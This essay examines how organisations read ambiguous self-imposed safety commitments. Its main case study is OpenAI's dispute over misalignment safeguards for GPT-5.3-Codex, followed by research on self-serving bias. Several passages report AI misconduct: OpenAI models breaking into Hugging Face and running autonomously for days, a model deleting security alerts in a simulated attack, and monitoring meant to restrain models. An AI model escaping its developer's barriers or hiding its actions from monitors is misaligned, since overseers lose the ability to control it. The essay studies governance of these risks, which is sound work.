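# How organisations interpret ambiguous self-imposed safety commitments, and who checks the reading

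## What a self-imposed safety commitment is and how it comes to bind

A self-imposed safety commitment is a limit or duty that an organisation drafts for itself, alone or with others, whether or not a law or licence later makes it binding. Nuclear operators propose the pressures and temperatures within which their reactors may run. Drug makers specify how staff must mix, heat and test each batch, and banks limit how much their traders may lose. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish lists of the dangerous abilities they will test for and the precautions they will take if they find one. Each of these organisations eventually meets a case that the wording does not settle, and usually the organisation itself decides what its commitment requires.

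A regulator's rule differs from a self-imposed commitment in who chose the words. In the 1970s, US nuclear regulators set 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit as the highest temperature that the metal tubes around reactor fuel may reach in calculations of an accident in which the reactor loses its cooling water. Operators can argue about how to do the calculation, but they did not pick the number and cannot claim special knowledge of what the regulators meant by it. An operator that drafted its own limit can claim such knowledge, often truthfully, because its engineers wrote the sentence and remember why. This is the best reason to trust an organisation's reading of its own commitment, but a strict reading also costs that organisation more money than a loose one.

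Who drafts a commitment does not determine who can enforce it. A federal licence can include a limit that a company wrote itself, and even a text signed by heads of government may not bind anyone.

### Four degrees of bindingness

The first degree is a bare promise. No court or agency enforces it, and breaking it does some damage to the promiser's reputation. A recent case is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which governments and AI companies agreed to at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The official text is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but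 not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

The developers who signed promised to support testing of their models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories appointed nobody to judge what is appropriate, so each developer decides for itself, and one that admits no outside testers today could call that its existing practice. Another clause of the declaration commits all signatories, without such qualifiers, to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A critic of the companies would quote this general clause, while a company lawyer would quote the qualified one and add that a specific provision normally prevails over a general one.

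Vague wording is a separate problem from weak enforcement. In Paris, developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and that promise has no "where appropriate" attached. The duty is fairly clear, but nobody can enforce it. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, complained that such statements fail without regulators to follow them up. He did not object to anything in the declaration itself.

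AI companies made more promises of this kind in late 2026. On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, as reported in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company undertakes to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but criticises the accord for not compelling anyone to adopt them. In December several of the same companies signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. These are a borderline case of a self-imposed commitment because,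 according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, a nonprofit called the Ditchley Foundation drafted them.

A commitment reaches the second degree when it is a public statement covered by consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including false safety promises that a company chose to make. The video-meeting company Zoom advertised "end-to-end" encryption, a term engineers use when only the people on a call can unscramble it, but Zoom held keys that could have opened its customers' meetings. In March 2020 a spokesperson told the news site The Intercept that Zoom used the phrase for the connection between one Zoom endpoint and another, a reading on which Zoom's servers could count as an end. Later that year the FTC charged that the claim had misled users, and Zoom settled.

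The Zoom example shows that, at this degree, an outside body can set aside a company's reading of its own words in favour of what customers would reasonably have understood. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the same possibility in the White House accord: once AI companies have made their commitments in public, the FTC could punish those that break them, which would make the accord more than a bare promise. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the FTC would have to show that a pledge made beside a president was also a claim that mattered to consumers. A company that expects an agency to hold it to its words also has a reason to publish fewer commitments, or to hedge them.

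At the third degree, a general rule requires the firm to follow its own internal procedure, as in US drug manufacturing. Section 211.100 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to have written production procedures designed to assure that a drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity it is supposed to have. The firm's quality control unit must approve the procedures and any change to them. Staff must follow them, and must record and justify every deviation. If a firm's procedure requires workers to blend a powder for twenty minutes, and they blend it for fifteen and write nothing down, the firm has broken federal law, although no federal rule requires twenty minutes. The law treats the resulting batch as adulterated even if every tablet in it is sound. If the firm had written fifteen minutes into its procedure, the same conduct would have been lawful,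 at least under this provision.

The Food and Drug Administration, which inspects the factories, can therefore hold a firm to procedures that the firm wrote itself. But the firm can rewrite a procedure that has become inconvenient, as long as the change stays within the terms of the drug's approval and the firm's quality unit agrees.

In the fourth degree, the organisation also gives up control of the wording, as when a nuclear operator proposes a limit and the regulator writes it into a licence. Section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, requires anyone who applies to run a US reactor to propose technical specifications, which are the plant's operating limits. These come from the applicant's safety analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes them in the licence and may add others. From then on, the operator needs the Commission's approval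 to change them.

In this regulation, a safety limit is a bound on an important variable, such as pressure, that protects the physical barriers holding in radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the Commission and review the cause, and may not restart without the Commission's authorisation. A "limiting condition for operation" sets the lowest equipment performance that safe operation allows, such as how many emergency pumps must be in working order. An operator that falls below it must shut down or take a remedial step that the specifications permit.

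Section 50.36 also separates the limits from the reasons for them. The applicant must submit a summary of the reasons for its specifications, but the summary does not become part of them. When the wording of a limit is unclear, as it has been in disputes between operators and inspectors, both sides can consult the operator's own explanation. Some old licences, however, designated no technical specifications. For these, the regulation treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications, so every statement the operator made in it is a limit.

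### Why regulators let firms write their own limits

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, gives the standard explanation of why a government would let the party it wants to restrain draft the rules. It sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government steps in. The government can prescribe equipment or methods, such as a particular guard on a machine, or results, such as a maximum amount of bacteria per gram of meat. It can also step in at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures against them and follow those procedures. Coglianese and Lazer called this last approach management-based regulation, and they drew their cases from food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals. A food processor, for instance, has to identify the points in its production line where contamination could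 enter and set its own limits at each.

In their account, the approach that suits an industry depends on how much its firms differ and how well the government can measure results. If the firms are alike, the government can prescribe one technology for all of them. If results are easy to measure, it can set a target and let firms choose how to meet it. Planning requirements make sense where firms differ and results are hard to observe, because firms in that position know things about their own risks that an agency could learn only at great expense.

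Section 211.100 fits this description well. Drug makers produce thousands of different products, and the tests that would show a tablet is sound often destroy it, so an agency cannot rely on checking the output. Reactors fit in part, because plants differ in design and a regulator cannot wait for meltdowns to measure safety. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, fits for the further reason that the technology changes faster than an agency can write rules.

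Coglianese and Lazer also saw that a firm's interest in safety, though real, is smaller than the public's, because others bear part of the harm from an accident. A firm left to plan for itself may therefore plan just enough to satisfy an inspector. To prevent this, the government has to tell a good plan from a poor one, but it delegated the planning because it lacked much of the knowledge needed to do that.

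Under this arrangement, the operator that wrote the rule is also the first to interpret any unclear wording. If a pump is running badly at night, the operator decides whether it still meets the limiting condition. The regulator does not take part in that decision and may hear of it only afterwards. Under section 50.36, a power reactor operator that fails to meet such a condition notifies the Commission if separate reporting rules require it, so the operator's judgement of what happened also affects whether anyone outside can assess it.

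OpenAI's plan to admit outside evaluators is an example of the same thing among bare promises. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme partly meets the promise by giving evaluators access to materials an employee could see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these include source code, training data and saved copies of models in training, as far as each evaluation needs them. But the programme falls well short of giving evaluators an employee's access to colleagues. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers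 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, added that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

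OpenAI had two promises it could measure the programme against, and nobody had the standing to tell it which to use. It presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which ask only for a partnership with an independent auditor or evaluator. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that description plausible and welcomed the choice of evaluators, but pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge, which the programme does not meet.

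Still, the episode is weak evidence that unenforceable promises can have some effect, since OpenAI named an unenforceable accord as one reason for opening internal systems to outsiders. It is hard to say how much the accord contributed, because California had sued the company over the Hugging Face attack that same week, and ITPro attributes the programme to political pressure.

### The documents that AI developers write

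AI developers set out their commitments in a few documents. The main one is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework as of May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most frameworks deal with catastrophes involving biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system.

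A framework sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set one threshold at a model that could give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means help beyond what novices could get without the model. OpenAI's staff have to decide how much help is meaningful while a finished model is waiting for release.

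A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as monitoring how people use it, training it to refuse certain requests, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. When developers release a model, they usually publish a safety report called a system card. Outsiders often learn how the developer applied its thresholds only from the system card, when the model is already in use.

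Unlike a framework, which restrains the developer, the usage policy restrains customers by setting rules on what they may do with the developer's models. The developer writes both and is the first to interpret them.

Outsiders can check little of this. Homewood and colleagues write that the people who carry out a framework have information that nearly everyone else lacks, and that even the company's board and senior managers may not know whether staff are following it. They also distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company keeps to its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. A developer that promised too little could pass the compliance review and fail the adequacy review.

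Until the end of 2025, a developer's safety framework in the United States was a promise with no legal force, or at most a public statement that could be challenged under consumer law. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This brings the framework closer to a drug maker's written procedures, which the company writes itself but is legally required to follow.

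## How a commitment turns out to be unclear: OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards

A written commitment can be unclear about five things: whom or what it covers, what triggers it, how to measure the trigger, what action it requires, and by when. Suppose a nuclear operator has promised to repair defective cooling pumps promptly. Its engineers might disagree about whether the promise covers an unconnected spare pump. They might also disagree about the trigger, since "defective" could mean that a pump has stopped or only that it runs below its rated flow. If they settle on flow below 90% of the rating, they still have to choose how to test it and decide what to conclude when the gauge sticks. A temporary patch may or may not count as a repair, and "promptly" could mean tonight or before the next inspection.

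Disagreements about facts require different evidence from disagreements about what a commitment means. A better gauge can show how fast the water is flowing, but not what the operator meant by "defective". An organisation that has plainly crossed a limit can also shift the argument from facts to meaning by claiming that the limit covered something else.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in August 2025, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI developers. xAI's safety framework barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The number left no room for argument about the trigger or the measurement, so xAI argued about coverage: the limit, it said, did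 not apply to a model designed for coding.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier that year was about both which releases a commitment covered and when the report was due. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other developers had promised to publish safety reports for all new significant public releases. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, Google's name for such a report. Within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental", had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a card on 16 April, three weeks after the release and two months before it declared the model generally available.

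Google's reading is defensible, because a developer learns from a trial release and may change the model before the full launch. But Google chose the label "experimental" itself, and the label did not reduce the number of people who could use the model. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a similar pledge that developers had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it.

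A trigger can be unclear because it depends on a word of degree. Google has promised new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson did not dispute that this was material, but said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations.

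OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the best example of a commitment whose required action is unclear. Before OpenAI deploys a model with a High level of dangerous capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary published online the same month, objected that this wording would suit any level of danger, because OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

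The same framework contains a rule that is unclear about when it applies. OpenAI had to interpret it in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The wording of the rule

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set a High threshold and a higher Critical threshold in each area. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The framework's first table has a row for each threshold, with columns for the capability, the associated risk of severe harm, and "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". At the High level, the safeguards column contains the following requirements.

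| Area | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

Misuse safeguards protect against people who would use the model to do harm, while misalignment safeguards protect against the model itself, in case it acts on aims its developers do not share. "Internal deployment" is use inside OpenAI, where a model may write the company's code and run on its computers. OpenAI did not define "large-scale".

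The risk column for cybersecurity describes two dangers. One is that attackers could automate existing kinds of cyberattack and carry out more of them. The other is that a model could get past the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI uses to restrain it, which would leave the company unable to track other risks. The sentence on the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a condition that does not appear in the safeguards column.

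The rule therefore has two possible readings. If the entry in the safeguards column states the full condition, OpenAI must apply misalignment safeguards whenever it uses a model with High cyber capability widely inside the company. If the risk column narrows that condition, OpenAI must apply them only when the model also has long-range autonomy.

A second table covers "research categories", which are capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track in the same way. OpenAI defined one of these, long-range autonomy, as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. Beside the definition, under the heading "Potential response", the table includes an instruction to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked area. This could mean that every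 model at High needs a report, or that only those that also have long-range autonomy do.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that OpenAI was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out. The model had passed the preset marks on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations: professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on computer networks. It succeeded in 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

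OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse at length, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations, and identity checks for customers who often used its riskier functions. The passage on misalignment and internal deployment is much shorter. It ends with a note saying that OpenAI had "recently realized" its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability requires safeguards. The "intended meaning" was that safeguards are needed when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it would make this more explicit in future versions.

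In the same passage, OpenAI said it did not yet have evidence that the model had long-range autonomy. It also admitted that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for that capability, and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. Its system for monitoring internal use checked the model's activity only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment, but took the results as a sign that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment.

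The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby violating California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's three main arguments. The first was that OpenAI had put the model in the High category without appearing to have the misalignment safeguards that go with it. The second was that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The third was that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

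Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of claiming that the rule was unclear instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. He wrote of the relevant documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and said the Midas Project had misread the framework. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based that claim about autonomy on its substitute tests and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.

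### The case for each reading

OpenAI's reading fits well with how the framework is organised. The safeguards in the disputed column are "risk-specific", and under OpenAI's procedure, staff choose them by identifying the plausible ways a severe harm could occur in a given deployment and finding safeguards for each. In the cybersecurity row, the only way the model itself causes the harm depends on long-range autonomy. A model that loses track of its task after a few steps cannot complete an escape from OpenAI's systems, so safeguards against an escape would serve no purpose. Similarly, a factory's safety manual might list "fire, where solvents are stored" as a hazard and "sprinklers" as the measure, and few readers would conclude that a building without solvents needs sprinklers.

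On the whole, the second table also supports OpenAI's reading. Each of the other research categories has a response that assumes the model has the capability. For example, the response to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests, is to adopt a testing method that overcomes it, which is only needed for a model that sandbags. By analogy, the response to long-range autonomy applies only to models that have it. On the alternative reading, a High rating in biology would also require a misalignment report. OpenAI had already rated several earlier models High in biology, so it would have been breaking the rule for some time. That is possible, but OpenAI more likely never meant the table that way.

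Ten months before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability but added "probably". A footnote explained that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was not clear. The commentary calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so it was not written to favour the company. OpenAI therefore did not invent the ambiguity to excuse a release, and Calvin's claim that the rule is unambiguous is too strong. But the commentary also treated the stricter reading as more probable, and it shows that a careful outsider could find the problem in the month the framework came out. OpenAI had most of a year to correct the wording before it had a model to release.

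Critics point out that the disputed entry begins with the word "Require" and already contains one condition, that the safeguards are for *large-scale internal deployment*. They argue that the drafters could have added long-range autonomy as a second condition there. On this view, the risk column gives the reason for the rule, and a rule can apply more widely than its reason. For example, a speed limit outside a school still applies during the holidays. US nuclear regulations avoid this ambiguity by keeping limits separate from the reasons for them. OpenAI put the reason and the rule in the same row and did not explain how one affects the other.

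The critics can find further support in a third table, which lists the claims OpenAI might make to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The others are that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, and that it lacks the access it would need to do harm. According to an appendix, one or more of these claims must cover every plausible known route to severe harm, and evaluations of long-range autonomy can support the first claim. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and there would be little point in listing it if it meant that the requirement never applied. OpenAI could reply that it called the appendix illustrative, and that the same appendix refers to risks that arise when models can act autonomously. That reply weakens the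 critics' argument somewhat, but does not explain why the claim is on the list.

OpenAI has to prove more if a lack of autonomy meets the requirement than if it prevents the requirement from arising, even though a model without autonomy would pass either way. Under the first, stricter reading, OpenAI must produce a safeguards report that describes how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and where the evidence is weak. The Safety Advisory Group must then find that it is confident in the result before it recommends deployment. Under OpenAI's reading, the company can skip the report if it judges that the model lacks autonomy, and the framework does not specify how good the evidence for that judgement must be.

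OpenAI could argue that it provided the report in substance. The passage on internal deployment is in a part of the system card that OpenAI presents as the public summary of an internal safeguards report on cybersecurity, and there OpenAI claims that the model lacks autonomy. But under the framework, autonomy evaluations should support that claim, and OpenAI had just acknowledged that it had no robust ones.

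Under OpenAI's interpretation of the trigger, whether it had to apply the safeguards therefore depended on long-range autonomy, an ability it could not measure well. It had known of this gap since 2025, when it wrote in the framework that the threat models for long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for a tracked category. This is a reason to doubt that the drafters meant any requirement to depend on autonomy, though they may have expected the tests to be ready in time.

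The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that had early access, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of them, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alert system and deleted the alerts. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it often asked for hints or gave up, against instructions. The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned that the model's growing abilities might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. A claim that a model lacks autonomy is such an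 argument.

A reader who accepts OpenAI's interpretation can still object to how the company applied it. Under that interpretation, the safeguards are required when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, but OpenAI used a different standard of evidence for each. It treated the first condition as met because it could not rule out High cyber capability. It treated the second as not met because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, although its tests were too weak to rule that out either. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would have had to apply the safeguards. OpenAI might answer that it had several purpose-built cyber tests, with thresholds set in advance that the model had passed, and nothing comparable for autonomy. But if a company could avoid a duty by not having a good test, it would have little reason to build one.

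The rule's wording is ambiguous. The stricter reading fits the wording somewhat better, while OpenAI's reading fits the stated reason for the rule. The weakest part of OpenAI's position is its conclusion that the model lacked autonomy, and a clearer rule would not have fixed that weakness.

### What happened afterwards

California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, did not publicly take a side. A representative told Nolan in February that the office could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

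On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that California law requires. It repeats the definition of High cyber capability almost word for word, under the name "Tier 2", but replaces the rule on misalignment safeguards with a general commitment to apply "appropriate safety mitigations". OpenAI also wrote that its process for assessing and reducing risk covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The disputed rule therefore remained OpenAI's policy, but it was no longer in the document that OpenAI offers as its legal framework.

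The argument changed again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The company had been treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, and the models reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, recalled OpenAI's defence from February and asked "where are the safeguards now". Both conditions in OpenAI's trigger now seemed to be met, so his question applied under either reading of the rule. Most of the experts Nolan spoke to had by then moved on to the larger question of whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer that directly and promised a technical report on the incident.

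The break-in shows that the danger described in the risk column, a model getting past the company's own barriers, was real within six months of the dispute. GPT-5.3-Codex was an older and weaker model, so the break-in does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about it.

OpenAI then changed its practice considerably. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models use tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff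 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

The new monitoring rule has a clearer trigger than the old one. Staff decide whether a model is at least as capable as a particular model they already know, rather than whether it has long-range autonomy, which would require a test that nobody has built. They can still disagree about the comparison, because one model may be better at some tasks and worse at others.

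The text of the Preparedness Framework changed more slowly than OpenAI's practice. In August OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" the document. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September announcement that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold, still linked to the April 2025 framework. At the end of September the company issued guidelines for safer training and said it was working on a framework to codify them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these guidelines do not cover internal deployment, so they could not settle the February dispute. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described internal deployment as a stage at which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.

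### How much the whole framework demands

The dispute concerned one entry in one table, but Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined the entire document in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used a method from the study of affordances, which are the actions an object makes easier or harder for its users. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. Treating the policy as such an object, they asked which actions it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, and for whom. To see which dangers it deals with, they compared it with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

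The researchers found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in the catalogue, encourages the company to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows its chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. They concluded that such a policy does not guarantee that OpenAI will reduce any risk.

The finding about the small minority of risks is accurate but not very damaging. OpenAI deliberately limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and addressed some other risks, such as political persuasion, elsewhere. The point about "Medium" capabilities is open to question, because version 2 had dropped that label. The label can only refer to models below High, which by OpenAI's definition do not significantly increase the existing risk of severe harm. The point will persuade critics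 who think the High threshold should be lower, but the classification of verbs does not show where the threshold should be.

The finding about the chief executive is better supported and bears directly on the Codex dispute. OpenAI wrote in one section of the framework that models with High capability "must" have sufficient safeguards before deployment. In an appendix, it gave the chief executive or a designee the power to make all final decisions, including accepting any remaining risk. The board may reverse such a decision but does not have to review it. OpenAI's leaders could therefore have accepted the stricter reading in February, acknowledged that the misalignment safeguards were not ready, and released GPT-5.3-Codex anyway. That would have broken the framework unless the power to accept risk overrides the word "must", which OpenAI also left unclear in the text.

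## Why organisations tend to read unclear rules in their own favour

A self-favourable reading leaves the organisation with more money, time or freedom than another available reading would. It can also be the correct one. If a nuclear operator has promised to repair pumps "promptly" and takes the word to mean before the next inspection, it saves the cost of a night shift. But that may also be what its engineers meant when they wrote the promise.

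If the engineers think the word means tonight, they are lying if they tell an inspector it means next month, and knowingly breaching the commitment if they leave the pump alone. But people who adopt a self-favourable reading may sincerely believe it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether they do, because they see the interpretation and not the belief behind it. Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of calling its rule unclear to avoid admitting a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex. His accusation was partly about what OpenAI's staff believed, and nobody can settle that by studying the framework.

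An organisation can drift towards readings that favour it without anyone being dishonest. An unclear rule has several reasonable readings, and people tend to find a reading more convincing if they gain from it. Once they have adopted it, the organisation builds it into procedures and precedents, and later staff apply it without considering the alternatives. If this is true, an organisation's readings will be too lenient on average, though any particular one may be right.

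The disputes over OpenAI's and Google's commitments show that an unclear rule can have more than one defensible reading. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on whether having a stake in the outcome changes which reading people believe.

### How a stake changes judgement

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known of these experiments. Students were paired as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 after a collision with a car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and knew that the other had read them too. Each student privately wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and guessed what a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the judge's award, which was $30,560, earned a one-dollar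 bonus. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't agree, the judge's award applied.

The experimenters varied when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the testimony, and others after reading it and making their guesses. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that plaintiffs and defendants who knew their side first gave significantly different figures for the fair settlement and the judge's award, each leaning towards their own interest. These pairs also took longer to settle, and 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who read first. Everyone had the same incentives by the time they bargained, so the students who knew their side first did worse because they had read the evidence with a stake already in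 mind.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role before reading the case again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses explain the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. A sceptic could fairly call the replication a failure, but Hippel and Hoeppner called it successful because the difference was in the same direction and the participants' lopsided weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing the role.

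*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested a question of law, which is closer to interpreting a safety commitment than a mainly factual dispute, such as a lawsuit over a road accident. In six semesters of classes at two leading US law schools, 391 students took part in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, which depended on what counts as a "personal benefit" to an insider who leaks information. Spamann randomly assigned each student to represent the government, represent the accused trader, or serve as a justice. After arguments that usually lasted ten minutes, the students predicted who would win. Half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with 20% of the trader's lawyers and 40% of the justices.

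In the last two semesters, Spamann reminded a random half of the students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect on the bias, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Spamann points out that the average gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased.

Spamann avoids the term "self-serving bias" because earlier researchers had found that the bias persists after people leave the role and have nothing more to gain. It may come from building a coherent case. If so, an AI developer could not remove it by cancelling its staff's launch bonuses, because an engineer who has spent a month preparing the argument that a model is ready for release may find that argument convincing regardless of pay.

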